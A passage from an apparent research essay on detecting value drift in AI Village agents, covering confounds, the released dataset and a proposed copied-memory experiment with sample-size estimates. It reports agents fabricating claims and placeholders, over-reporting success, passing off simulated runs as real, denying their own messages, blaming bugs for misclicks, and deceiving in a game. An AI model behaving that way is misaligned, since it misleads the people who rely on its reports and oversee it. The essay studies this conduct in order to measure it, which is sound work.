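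A growing roster makes the problem worse. The Village had four agents in July 2025 and eleven when Tekofsky wrote her review, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were in both groups. Suppose each of the four July agents made 6 false claims per 100 hours. If the two that stayed later made 12 each and the nine newcomers made 3 each, the average would fall from 6 to about 4.6, even though the rate had doubled for the only two agents that can be compared over time.

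Sage also chose which agents left. According to Tekofsky, it retires agents that cannot use the tools, such as Grok 4, or that unduly derail the others, such as o3. Removing an agent because it spreads false information will usually lower the average amount of it, even if the other agents behave as before. In June 2026 Binksmith wrote that Sage had not needed to retire a disruptive agent for many months. Agents now sometimes leave because a company withdraws the model, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Fable 5 lasted only a few days because Anthropic suspended access to it after a US export-control order. These departures depend less on how the agent behaved, so the effect of departures on the averages may differ between 2025 and 2026.

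### One goal at a time

For most of 2025 all the agents had the same goal at the same time, and staff rarely repeated one. We can write an agent's behaviour in a given week as a sum:

behaviour = agent's usual level + effect of the date + effect of the goal

Suppose an agent spends 10% of its time on spreadsheets during a week of fundraising in April and 30% during a week of a contest in July. The 20-point increase could come entirely from the passage of time, a possible sign of drift, or entirely from the contest. The agent could also have become less inclined to use spreadsheets, lowering the share by 10 points, while the contest raised it by 30. The two observations fit all three explanations equally well, and measuring the same two weeks more precisely would not show which is correct.

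The merchandise contest shows how much the goal can matter. In June 2025, while they were cooperating on the park event, all four agents believed in o3's imaginary mailing list. A few weeks later the same four were competing, and Claude Opus 4 advertised a mysterious 38.5% discount. According to AI Digest's AI-written summary, o3 went through Opus 4's checkout and published an article showing that the discount did not exist. This is weak evidence that o3 had learned to check claims, because the contest gave it a reason to doubt a rival, and afterwards it went back to making unchecked claims of its own.

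A goal can also make an agent's old preoccupation part of its assigned work. In April 2026 staff asked each agent to build an online world that expressed who it was. AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro started a "Hostile Environment World" that simulated corrupt files, ghost directories and other computer trouble. This was a reasonable answer to the assignment, although Gemini never put the world online. If the goal that week had been to play chess, the same project would have been another case of an agent neglecting its task for imaginary bugs.

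Repeating a goal removes its effect from a comparison only if the goal is really the same both times. The Village's two fundraisers had different goals, and so did its two public events. In 2025 the agents searched for a venue for weeks before staff told them to pick a park. In June 2026, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), the agents had a venue by the middle of the first afternoon. They were faster largely because Sage had assigned Schiavo, the host of the 2025 event, to help them, and she offered two venues and signed the rental agreement. None of the four agents organising the 2026 event had worked on the first. The 2026 event drew 15 people, fewer than the first, despite more than 70 sign-ups.

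Since 2026 Sage has sometimes run two goals at once. Binksmith explains that the #best room holds the most capable model from each leading company and the best open-source model, while the #rest room holds all the others. While #best organised the June event, the eleven agents in #rest had the goal "Surprise each other!" Both rooms worked in the same week, so the date doesn't confound a comparison between them. But the stronger models had one goal and the weaker models the other, so differences in behaviour could come from either the goal or the models' ability. Staff have also given some agents individual goals, which appear in the prompt below the shared one. For those agents too, the effect of the goal is hard to separate from that of the model.

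### The free-choice weeks

The best candidates for a fair comparison are the periods when staff let the agents do as they liked. There were at least nine between May 2025 and April 2026, though some lasted only two or three days. In an ordinary week, an agent's work reflects both its instructions and its own tendencies, which are hard to separate. Agents have less instruction to follow in the free-choice periods, so the projects they choose should reveal more about their values.

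Staff changed the invitation for each free week, so a change in the projects an agent chose could reflect the new invitation rather than drift. If the invitation had stayed the same, an agent that chose projects helping other people in its first three free weeks and projects about its own records in the next three would give us good reason to suspect drift. The table below shows four of the free weeks for three long-serving agents, based on AI Digest's AI-written summaries, including *Pursue whatever you'd like to* and *Choose your own goal!* (2025).

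| Week of | Staff's conditions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | None mentioned | Eight articles about AI | Reports on "platform instabilities" | Helped with o3's lost spreadsheet |
| 6 October 2025 | No documents, spreadsheets or bug reports | Charts of data and research papers | A news digest, then a review of collaboration tools | An archive of AI papers with digital checksums |
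| 8 December 2025 | Nothing from the previous goal; clear the inbox as a side-quest | Not mentioned | A catalogue of bugs, then two and a half days trying to receive one file | Clearing its inbox |
| 16 February 2026 | Something new; no sleeping, waiting or monitoring | A village archive, until it retired on 18 February | A program for sending email | A tool for checking calendar files |

Gemini's apparent loss of interest in bugs between August and October looks much more like a steady inclination held back for a week by an instruction than a real change. Staff had forbidden bug reports in October, and even then Gemini found "critical bugs" in all four of the collaboration tools it reviewed. It went back to cataloguing bugs in December, when the invitation no longer included the ban. In February it chose a different project but wrote up its failures as a case study. GPT-5 likewise kept checking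 and organising things throughout.

Binksmith imposed the October ban because the agents had been making so many spreadsheets and bug reports. Staff therefore changed the conditions partly in response to the behaviour a researcher would want to measure. When an agent develops a conspicuous habit, staff are likely to forbid it, and the habit then seems to fade by itself. The February request not to sleep, wait or monitor may have had a similar cause, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had been posting "I am waiting" every 45 seconds during the January election week.

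The previous goal also carries over into a free week. In late August, the week after the games contest, Claude Opus 4 played 2048 and Claude Opus 4.1 attempted a long series of Sudoku puzzles, so their choices may not reflect a taste for games. In February, right after a goal of getting a park cleaned, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a toolkit for park cleanups. Binksmith's December invitation addressed this most directly, by asking the agents to pick something entirely new and to record in their memory files that the old goal was over.

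Finally, agents often don't choose alone. During the August holiday, Binksmith suggested that they think of uses for the new tool for requesting human help, and they all ended up working on one environmental data project. In February, more than a dozen agents joined a sprint to write a history of the Village, and the history grew from 276 events to 487 in a day. An agent that joins such a project may care about history or may only be going along with the others. In January 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2, as elected leader, picked the project for everyone.

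### How changed company changes an agent

Every agent's prompt in the Village includes the latest chat messages, so the agents prompt one another. When a model joins or leaves, part of the prompt changes for all the others, even if staff edit nothing.

Viewers had the same kind of influence while they could write in the chat. During the merchandise contest, one of them suggested that Claude Opus 4 play a "dark overlord", and it posted villainous messages about its empire for days until Binksmith asked it to stop. A comparison of those days with the following month would have shown a striking change of personality, caused by one viewer's joke and then one request from staff.

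Other agents also affect how much an agent works. Kozobarich reports that once one agent announces it is finishing for the day, others do the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes early after several technically broken sessions and resumed work only after repeated nudges. Sage has since added an automatic nudge for idle agents. Kimi K2.6 joined near the end of the 2026 fundraiser, and Tekofsky writes that it seemed to pick up "every bad habit in the group", including posting too much on message boards for AI agents and then waiting. We do not know what it would have done in a busier group.

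Competition can push agents the other way. When the agents built online worlds in April 2026, staff encouraged each one to explore its own vision and not be swayed by the others. Several still began to compete over size. Claude Sonnet 4.6's world reached 70,000 locations, and Claude Opus 4.5 increased the number of hidden "secrets" in its world from 165 to 600,000 in two days. The others' announcements in the chat probably spurred them on, but staff had also told them to keep expanding their worlds all week, so the wording of the goal could explain at least part of their enthusiasm.

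Because the agents work in separate rooms, an agent's colleagues depend on its age. An agent generally moves from #best to #rest after its maker releases a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.7 was in #best on 27 April 2026, but by 8 June it was in #rest and Claude Opus 4.8 had replaced it. Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same way. The move gave these agents weaker colleagues, and often a different goal, just when they had been in the Village for several weeks and their memory files had begun to fill up. Comparing their first month with their third would therefore mix the effects of experience with those of the move. Agents can also see and affect what happens in the other room. On the night of the June event, Gemini 3.1 Pro read the other room's chat through the history search and stepped in to hide two spam messages.

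Tekofsky offers some evidence that working alongside other agents matters less than this suggests. In a few experiments, Sage gave one of the Village's goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group. But effectiveness measures only results. A group and a lone agent could pursue a goal in quite different ways and still do equally well, for instance if the group's many useful ideas were offset by time wasted on false alarms.

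Changes in the group also complicate the invented example, where A and B each made one more false claim and we counted this as change within the agents. If D's messages were misleading them, or if C had been correcting their mistakes before it left, replacing C with D caused that change as well. It would count as drift only if A and B kept making more false claims after the group changed again. GPT-5's record-keeping meets this condition, since GPT-5 was still issuing its certificates in November 2026, more than eleven months after o3 left, though it already had the habit when it arrived.

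### Agents that stayed

One way to avoid the composition effect is to follow only the agents that stayed. Any search for drift should begin with agents like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, because a change in one of them cannot come from Sage swapping the model. The other changes in the table could still explain it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began with three colleagues, a two-hour day, a chat full of viewers and no rule against emailing strangers. By the time it retired, it had over ten colleagues and a four-hour day, the viewers were gone, and staff had told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. If it sent no false emails to charities in 2026, that instruction would be enough to explain why.

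Comparing two long-serving agents over the same weeks can remove the effects of some changes they share. For example, if Gemini's false claims rose by 5 per 100 hours and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 4, most of Gemini's increase might come from something that affected both. The comparison works only if the change affects both agents equally. The extra clicking reminders go only to Gemini models, and the loss of helpful viewers probably hurt Gemini more than Sonnet, because Gemini got stuck more often.

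The agents that stayed are also not a random sample. Sage removed o3, one of the agents whose behaviour looked most like a change of aims. If drift makes agents disruptive and Sage removes disruptive agents, the group with the longest records will tend to exclude the agents that drift most.

Many of the changes to the setup should have helped agents stay on task. Agents got a reminder of their goal, a nudge when idle and, in Gemini's case, better instructions for clicking. They also lost a colleague who spread false information and the viewers who distracted them, though viewers had helped them too. An agent that seems more focused in 2026 than in 2025 may therefore owe much of the difference to these changes. An agent that gets worse despite them is more interesting, and the clearest case is Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief in an intelligent enemy in June 2026. But the longer record makes a dramatic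 episode more likely, and Gemini dropped the belief after two simple tests.

An agent that stayed might also have changed if the company updated its model without renaming it. "GPT-5" in one month would then have slightly different weights from "GPT-5" in another. Binksmith's description of the setup and Tekofsky's review neither mention such an update nor rule one out. AI Digest's log of changes to the Village covers model upgrades, but it can include a company's silent update only if Sage's staff noticed it. The dataset also gives each agent's model string, which tells the company's server which model to run. A silent update is much less likely if the string refers to one fixed version than if it refers to whatever version is current.

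## What the transcripts record and what they leave out

In June 2026 Sage released the Village's records, going back to the first day, to researchers. Researchers can use them to settle many disputes about what an agent did, including some in which the agents' own accounts or the published summaries are wrong, but it is much harder to find out why an agent did it. Anyone looking for drift also has to allow for changes in the records, because the agents' memory system, their working hours and the form in which companies reveal a model's reasoning have changed since 2025.

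### The dataset

AI Digest reviews each request for access by hand. Researchers must agree not to train AI systems on the data without permission and not to try to identify the people in it. The table gives approximate numbers from July 2026. They have grown since, because Sage adds new material roughly every week. The July version covered 31 agents, and by November AI Digest listed about 60 on its website.

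| Record | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 233,000 | A timeline of actions such as talking, waiting, starting a computer session or searching the history |
| Chat messages | 123,000 | Text, sender, room and time |
| Computer sessions | 37,000 | Which agent used its computer, and its stated aim |
| Computer turns | 1.14 million | One action, the model's message, the computer's response and a reference to a screenshot |
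| Memory entries | 165,000 | Notes that agents wrote for themselves |
| Summaries | 800 | AI-written accounts of days, agents and goals |
| Claude Code messages | 245,000 | Activity of the few agents that run in a different scaffold |

The computer turns are the most detailed of these. If an agent tries to press a "Publish" button, the turn contains the coordinates of the click and whatever the model wrote with it. By comparing the coordinates with the screenshots from before and after the click, a researcher can often tell a misclick from a real fault, which Gemini 2.5 Pro could rarely do.

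### The change log

Sage has not published the Village's code, so researchers can't look up which instructions or tools an agent had on a given day. The dataset does include a dated log of prompt edits, new and discontinued tools, model upgrades, and changes to the memory system and roster. AI Digest wants users to read the log first so they can distinguish a shift in the agents' behaviour from the effects of Sage's changes.

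At the current rate of one memory consolidation every 40 actions, 1.14 million computer turns would have produced only about 28,500 memory entries, but the dataset has almost six times as many. Many of the extra entries probably date from the earlier scheme, when agents added notes more often. Someone who counted entries without knowing about the switch might conclude that the agents had lost interest in keeping notes, when Sage had only changed how often it asked for them.

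### Missing and unreliable records

The most serious omission is the exact text of the prompts. Sage has held back the raw logs of its calls to the models, though it may share them with vetted researchers. Researchers can rebuild much of a prompt from the memory entries, chat messages and computer turns, but not the part that staff wrote. Binksmith says staff sometimes step in because agents are understandably confused about something staff forgot to explain in the prompt. A researcher who can't see the prompt may mistake this confusion for carelessness or defiance.

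Sage also removed passwords and access keys, and replaced a small number of screenshots that a check had flagged, often wrongly, for personal information. Agents see personal information mostly when they deal with people outside the Village, so outreach and recruitment probably have more of these gaps than, say, chess. Sage also removed long blocks of base64, a way of writing any file as plain text. According to AI Digest, DeepSeek-V3.2 used to send files to other agents by pasting them into the chat as base64, so some of those files may be missing.

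The AI-written summaries are much easier to read than the logs, but the models that wrote them could not see inside the computer sessions and had to rely largely on what the agents said in the chat. This probably explains why one summary includes a Mahjong win by Claude Opus 4.1 that never happened, and why another repeats Gemini's complaint that it could not list a product. Summaries can also miss what happens later. AI Digest's summary for 22 June 2026 describes Gemini as fully recovering from its belief in a hostile adversary within an afternoon. Only the profile that AI Digest updated in November adds that the retraction did not last.

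Agents' reports of their own work need checking too, and AI Digest advises researchers to compare them with the screenshots. Binksmith suggests finding out which agents over-report success the most. This would require checking each victory announcement in the chat against the screen, since an agent that announces success often may just succeed often. Another AI model could do this faster, but it might misread the same screens.

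DeepSeek-V3.2 works only through typed commands and leaves no screenshots, so a researcher who checked claims only against screenshots would never catch its false ones. But its commands and the computer's output are exact text, which makes some of its claims easier to check than those of an agent that clicks. AI Digest reports that DeepSeek ran experiments on other models for Kimi K2.6 and later admitted that some of the runs were simulations, because it had no API access. Its command history should show which runs were real.

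The agents that use Claude Code, including the second instance of Claude Opus 4.5, have separate logs in a different format. These contain about 800 messages per session, while the other agents' sessions average about 31 turns. If both kinds of agent made one false claim per thousand messages or turns, those using Claude Code would make about 26 times as many per session. Much of that difference could come from how the two scaffolds divide the work.

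### The "easy peasy" Geminis

AI companies often withhold a model's raw reasoning and provide a summary instead. Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking* confirms that developers receive summaries of Gemini models' reasoning.

By February 2026, Kozobarich and Horwitz had noticed that the visible reasoning of both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had become relaxed and jokey, with some swearing and frequent use of "easy peasy". In this reasoning, the agents often treated problems as simple misclicks. But their chat messages and memory files were as dramatic as before, and the agents kept reporting bugs.

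A viewer who read only the reasoning might think that the Geminis had calmed down and learned to recognise their own mistakes. Someone who also read the chat might suspect that they knew they were misclicking and blamed the system anyway, a possibility Kozobarich and Horwitz take seriously. During one contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro congratulated the leading agents in the chat while calling DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4.5 "smug bastards" in its visible reasoning.

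The two observers suggest that the tone changed because a separate, smaller model had begun to summarise the Geminis' reasoning. Some of the thoughts opened with phrases like "the user wants me to be Gemini 2.5 today", which sounds like a model told to imitate another. The observers had also seen what they believed was a leaked copy of the summariser's instructions, which were to write as if the thoughts were its own.

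Evidence from outside the Village supports them. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user quotes a summary from Gemini 2.5 Flash: "No need to overthink it; this is a basic fact. Easy peasy." Nothing suggests that this model had Village memories, rivals or a history of misclicks, so the phrase is unlikely to come from experience in the Village. The summaries were also condescending about a harmless question, how many eggs are in a dozen. That makes "smug bastards" rather weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro resented its rivals. The user adds that system instructions don't influence the summaries. If so, Sage couldn't have changed their tone by editing the model's prompt.

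Google had already changed what developers could see at least once. In *Massive Regression*, a 2025 thread on the same forum, Google staff announced that the API was returning thought summaries for the first time. In another post there, staff said the API had not provided raw thoughts for the previous few months either. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in the Village by then. If Sage was using this API, the "thoughts" from Gemini's first weeks must be something else, perhaps text the model wrote openly before choosing an action. Comparing them with later thoughts would mean comparing two kinds of text.

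A model may have reasoned even when the transcript records no thought. According to Google, the thought summary may be empty because of the developer's settings or because the model did little reasoning. An encrypted version of the reasoning always comes with the summary, but Sage removed it from the dataset because it is useless outside the original call.

The Google post that mentions the missing raw thoughts calls the summaries "purely cosmetic", since the model has finished reasoning by the time they appear. This is true of a single reply, but each prompt in the Village includes the agent's recent thoughts, as Binksmith explains. If those thoughts are the summaries, Gemini reads the summariser's jokes and talk of misclicks as its own at the next step, and a change in the summariser could change the agent's behaviour. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed new hallucinations, including the imaginary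 chat icon, but could not tell whether they were connected to the summariser. Sage has withheld the prompts, which would show which version of its thoughts Gemini receives.

Researchers could still search the dataset for the first "easy peasy" from each Gemini. The two agents have separate memory files, so if both began using the phrase on the same day, the cause was probably outside them. Researchers could also check what Gemini did after describing a problem as a misclick in its thoughts. An agent that believes it misclicked will usually click again, while one that believes it has hit a bug is more likely to try a workaround or write a report.

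The same uncertainty affects Sage's search of reasoning summaries, which found 64 stated intentions to fabricate. A summariser with blunter wording might have produced more such statements from the same reasoning.

### More agents and longer days

Incidents can also become more frequent without any change in the agents. In spring 2025, four agents ran for two hours a day, or 8 agent hours. By February 2026, eleven agents ran for four hours a day, or 44 agent hours. If the agents had made false claims at the same rate per agent hour, viewers would have seen 5.5 times as many each day. The table assumes one incident per 100 agent hours in every row. Its figures come from Tekofsky and, for the last row, Kozobarich.

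| Period | Agents | Hours a day | Agent hours a day | Incidents in a five-day week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| July to September 2025 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 1.1 |
| October to December 2025 | 10 | 4 to 5 | 40 to 50 | 2 to 2.5 |
| February 2026 | 11 | 4 | 44 | 2.2 |
| Later in 2026 | 27 | 8 | 216 | 10.8 |

The effect is especially misleading for rare events. Suppose that agents do something alarming once every 1,000 agent hours on average, and that these events are independent. The chance of at least one in *n* agent hours is then 1 − e^(−n/1000). Over twelve weeks, that chance is 38% on the spring 2025 schedule (480 agent hours) and 93% on the February 2026 schedule (2,640 agent hours). Viewers could easily see their first alarming incident in 2026 and wrongly think that the agents had become more dangerous.

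It matters for such rates that AI Digest's "agent hours" are hours on the clock, not hours added up over agents. The Village's day numbers include weekends, but the agents have most weekends off, so by Day 252 (9 December 2025) they had worked on only about 180 days.

Some agents also take up much more of the record than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro had run for over 1,427 hours by early July 2026, according to AI Village, and AI Digest gives its average as 176 computer actions an hour. At that rate, one agent out of 31 took about 250,000 actions, more than a fifth of the computer turns in the July dataset. Gemini would therefore appear often in a collection of the Village's strangest moments even if it behaved no more strangely than the other agents.

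Dividing by an agent's hours does not fully solve this. The headline figures in AI Digest's profiles are 21 chat messages an hour for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By those figures, the older model has seven times as many chances per hour to post something alarming. Its total also includes hundreds of nearly identical announcements that it was waiting. In one it wrote, "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait." However, a chart in the profile of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows 1.6 messages an hour for that model and 7.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chart may cover a shorter period, but AI Digest does not explain the difference.

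### Which episodes get written up

Few people read the logs, so most of what outsiders know about the Village comes from episodes that staff and fans chose to write about. Binksmith says Sage can report only a fraction of what happens and that staff miss a great deal. The highlights for July 2026 are subtitled "The best threads of the month". Of the 23 posts AI Digest listed in November 2026, five mention Gemini in their titles and none mentions a GPT model in its title. GPT-5 had by then been neglecting goals for over a year, but its certificates make a less interesting story than a trapped AI's plea for help.

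Selection like this can make random variation look like a trend. Suppose the intensity of an agent's worst outburst each month varies at random, and a writer publishes a post only when an outburst is the most dramatic so far. The agent will seem to keep getting worse, because readers never hear about the milder months. Over 14 months, the writer would publish about three posts on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/14 ≈ 3.25).

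Gemini 2.5 Pro had been in the Village for about 14 months when it wrote its Manifesto. Its best-known crises by then were its plea for help, its withdrawal from the chess tournament and the Manifesto itself. Nobody at Sage strictly limits stories to episodes more dramatic than any before them, and Gemini's claims in June 2026 were more extreme than those of the previous summer. But even if the agent had no tendency to get worse, we could expect to read about three increasingly dramatic episodes in that time.

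### What happened and why

The dataset is most reliable on what an agent typed and when. A researcher can find the day a line first appeared in a memory file and follow it through later rewrites. Staff did something similar with placeholders that o3 had invented, such as usernames. They suspected that after enough rewrites, its memory file no longer mentioned that a placeholder was invented. AI Village reports that o3 did this "a lot" compared with other agents, but gives no counts. An agent may also act on an idea for weeks before writing it down, so the date of a line may not show when the idea began to influence the agent.

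An agent's authentic memory entry can still be wrong about what happened. Kozobarich writes that during an egg-sabotage game in early 2026, the agents voted out Claude Code, the second Opus 4.5, after it had a technical failure. The next day, staff told the agents that the failure was real, but one agent still recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues."

Motives are harder to establish, as another incident from the same game shows. Each day the agents secretly rolled a virtual die, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine progress update that it had rolled a one. When Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, Sonnet denied having revealed anything. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, and Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents could not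 find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information."

Anyone with the dataset can check whether the message was in the chat, but Sonnet's reason for denying it is less clear. Its job that day was to deceive the others, but it might have forgotten the post. If it consolidated its memory before the denial and kept no note of the post, it could have been honestly mistaken. If the post was still in its prompt, a lie is more likely, though agents can overlook things in their prompts. A recorded thought about misleading the others would be stronger evidence of a lie, though the wording might be a summariser's. The lack of such a thought would not show that Sonnet was sincere.

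## Comparison runs and the tests needed to detect value drift

Alongside the main run, Sage has done a few side experiments in which it changed an agent's memory, companions or scaffold. It has published examples and impressions from these experiments but very few counts. They still help with some questions that the main record leaves open.

### What Sage's side experiments isolate

o3 made up more than the Twitter login while its memory file was blank. When Sage asked agents with fresh memories to build personal websites, o3 invented a human called Alex Doe for its site. According to the AI Village blog, no other agent had this habit. Since o3 invented things without months of notes, the tendency probably came from the model itself.

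These runs can't show whether the Village made the habit worse. A run that starts with a blank file tests whether o3 invents placeholders, but the run has to be long enough to also test whether o3 later forgets that it invented them. Sage could put several fresh copies through the same number of rewrites and count how many placeholders each came to treat as real.

When Sage repeated the games goal without shared chat, agents stuck with their first game, but the lack of chat may not fully explain this. Tekofsky doesn't say how many times Sage repeated the goal, or whether the agents still had their memories of the original week. An agent that remembered a game might have stayed with it for that reason.

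Sage gave Village goals to single agents but reported only how effective they were. Comparing how they spent their time would be more informative, and GPT-5 would be a good subject. If a fresh copy of GPT-5 working alone also issued certificates nobody had asked for, neither other agents nor its history could be the cause.

The fine-tuned leader of May 2026 provided an accidental comparison. It was a copy of Kimi K2.6 and at first had trouble recognising itself in the Village. The Village's regular Kimi K2.6 was mildly confused in the same way that week, although it had not been when it first joined, according to the AI Village blog. If only the regular Kimi had been confused, its accumulated notes would be the obvious explanation. But the leader had hardly any notes, so something in the setup or the chat may have affected both copies. Even this is uncertain because fine-tuning may have caused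 the leader's confusion, though according to the blog, this is unlikely.

### Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5

The longest comparison began on 26 January 2026, when Sage added a second Claude Opus 4.5. Binksmith and his colleagues saw no major difference in competence, but the two copies worked differently, according to the statistics in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* and *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)*.

| Rate per hour | Original copy | Claude Code copy |
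|---|---|---|
| Computer sessions | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Computer actions | 117 | 32 |
| Chat messages | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Orders given minus orders received | +0.3 | −0.2 |

The gap in actions probably comes from the scaffold, because one typed command can replace a long series of clicks. The session and action figures also cover different periods: only the first weeks for the Claude Code copy, but up to December 2026 for the original. The gap in giving orders is harder to explain. The original had two more months of experience, a different memory file and a different scaffold, and any of these could have made it more inclined to direct others. GitHub had also hidden the Claude Code copy's work from other users, so the copy often had to ask colleagues to resubmit that work, which would add to its chat messages.

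The original and the Claude Code copy had separate memories and different scaffolds, but both produced enormous quantities of numbered text. During a contest to report breaking news in early 2026, the Claude Code copy wrote a program to collect notices from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and its total rose from 2,700 "stories" to over 400,000 in a few days. In late May the original began writing numbered "fragments" of reflection, and the numbering eventually passed 845,000. This similarity suggests a trait of the model, but the two shared a chat, so the original could have read the Claude Code copy's announcements months before it started its fragments.

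Both copies also took part in the egg-sabotage game. The original lied about its role, got caught and confessed. The Claude Code copy announced that it had succeeded by adding a monster called the Cockatrice, which it described as a mythological creature that lays eggs. Tekofsky credits only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with deceiving the group, perhaps because she did not count such an obscure reference. Both copies were willing to deceive when the game required it, but one game is not enough to show that they differed in skill.

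### The copied-memory test

None of these comparisons follows an agent's values over time. Sage could do this with memory files it already has:

1. Choose an agent and copy its memory file as it stood after, say, one month, six months and twelve months.
2. Load each file into several new instances of the same model, all in the current scaffold. Start other instances with a blank file, and others with an equally long file about neutral events, because any long text in the prompt might affect behaviour.
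3. Give every instance the same tasks, working alone.
4. Repeat the tasks with each instance in a group of the same colleagues.
5. Put the twelve-month file into a different model and repeat the tasks again.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a natural candidate, since its outlook seemed to change several times and its model was still running in late 2026.

A blank copy doesn't know which accounts it has or how last month's project works, so it may fail at tasks where an experienced copy succeeds. The tasks should therefore measure an agent's choices more than its success. For example, they could test whether it reports a disappointing result accurately, drops a private project when staff ask it to, and tries a click again before reporting a bug.

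Staff could also give copies of the agents made at each date the same questions about values. The copies should be temporary, because an agent that answered during its main run could save its answers in its notes and repeat them the next time. AI Digest's onboarding worksheet, which agents fill in alone, already has similar questions. Agents say what they would do on a free day and rate themselves from 1 to 10 on scales such as protecting colleagues' feelings or telling them the truth.

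The worksheet for Claude Opus 4.5 also shows why asking an agent questions is not enough to detect drift. A copy that had not met the other agents, almost certainly a fresh one, predicted that on a free day it would "make something half-broken but interesting" and forget to finish it. In December 2026, when staff told the agents to maximise their own joy, the long-running Opus 4.5 had 219 numbered essays online by 4 December. The contrast could mean that a year in the Village changed what Opus likes to do, or equally that Opus is bad at predicting its own behaviour. To tell which, staff would have to give the long-running agent the same worksheet and give a fresh copy the same free week.

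The table shows how to read the main results.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The blank copies behave like all the others | The model |
| Copies with later files behave differently from blank ones, even alone | Memory |
| That difference disappears when staff delete false claims from the file | A false belief in memory |
| The copies behave one way alone and another way in a group | Company |
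| A different model behaves the same way when given the file | The text of the file, whichever model reads it |
| The difference grows with later files and lasts for weeks, across tasks and after corrections | Value drift |

The effect of deleting the false claims is hard to test in the main Village. Staff can correct a running agent only once under the same conditions, because the correction becomes part of its history. With copies of the agent, they can give one the file that blames an adversary and another the same file with the false claims removed, then see whether each returns to the assigned goal.

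Research outside the Village suggests that the test could detect something. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the settings that agents chose when using tools, with and without memories inserted by the researchers. A fixed rule determined whether the memories had made a setting worse. This happened in all eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a small share of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect. The researchers chose memories that would bias the agents, and a tool setting is very different from a value, but the result makes it plausible that a few lines in a long Village file can affect an agent's behaviour.

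Outside researchers could run much of the test with the memory entries that AI Digest has released. They would have to write their own version of the staff instructions, but all the copies would share it. A more serious limit is that once a company withdraws a model, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nobody outside the company can start a new copy.

### How many copies the test would need

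Suppose blank copies abandon the assigned task in 10% of sessions and copies with the twelve-month file do so in 20%. We want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The standard formula gives the number of independent sessions needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

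The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two products in the middle measure how much each rate varies by chance.

But sessions of the same instance are not independent. If an agent notes on Monday that an adversary controls its computer, that note will affect its sessions for the rest of the week. Statisticians handle this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of sessions from each instance and r is the correlation between them. With 50 sessions per instance and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The test then needs about 1,160 sessions per group, which would take 24 instances, and the Village has one.

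Running that one instance for longer adds little information. AI Digest counts 10,281 computer sessions for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the correlation between sessions is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 10 independent sessions, and adding more sessions would never raise that number above 10.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. If it were 0.01, six instances per group would be enough. Nobody can estimate the true correlation from a single instance, because it depends on how much instances differ from each other. The two copies of Opus 4.5 are too few to estimate it well.

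Running more instances for fewer sessions would be cheaper. With 10 sessions per instance instead of 50, the test needs 38 instances per group but only 380 sessions per group. Binksmith put the Village's costs at around $10,000 a month in mid-2026, when over fifteen agents ran for 20 hours a week. That is roughly $8 per agent hour. At Gemini's rate of five sessions an hour, two groups of 24 instances with 50 sessions each would cost less than $4,000, and two groups of 38 with 10 sessions each would cost about $1,200. The full test, with several dates and a group condition, would cost several times as much, but no more than running the Village for a few months.

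However, loading Gemini's notes into 24 new copies would only show how those notes affect the model. It would not show whether another Gemini would have written similar notes. To test for path dependence of this kind, Sage would need to run many Geminis separately for a year each, with separate colleagues, because agents in one chat influence each other. Twenty-four separate Villages would cost about $2.9 million a year at the mid-2026 rate, which is within the $4 million a year that Kokotajlo once suggested for the project.

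### Emergence World

The company Emergence AI has tried something closer to this over a shorter period. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten agents live for 15 days. The company ran five versions of the town, or worlds. Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of those four models. Every world had the same roles, tools, rules and starting resources. The agents had no common goal, but they had to earn energy to survive and could vote on new laws. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, although the agents had tools for all three.

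The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's web page, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. For the mixed world, the table also gives the paper's lower figure. Neither source explains the difference.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 |

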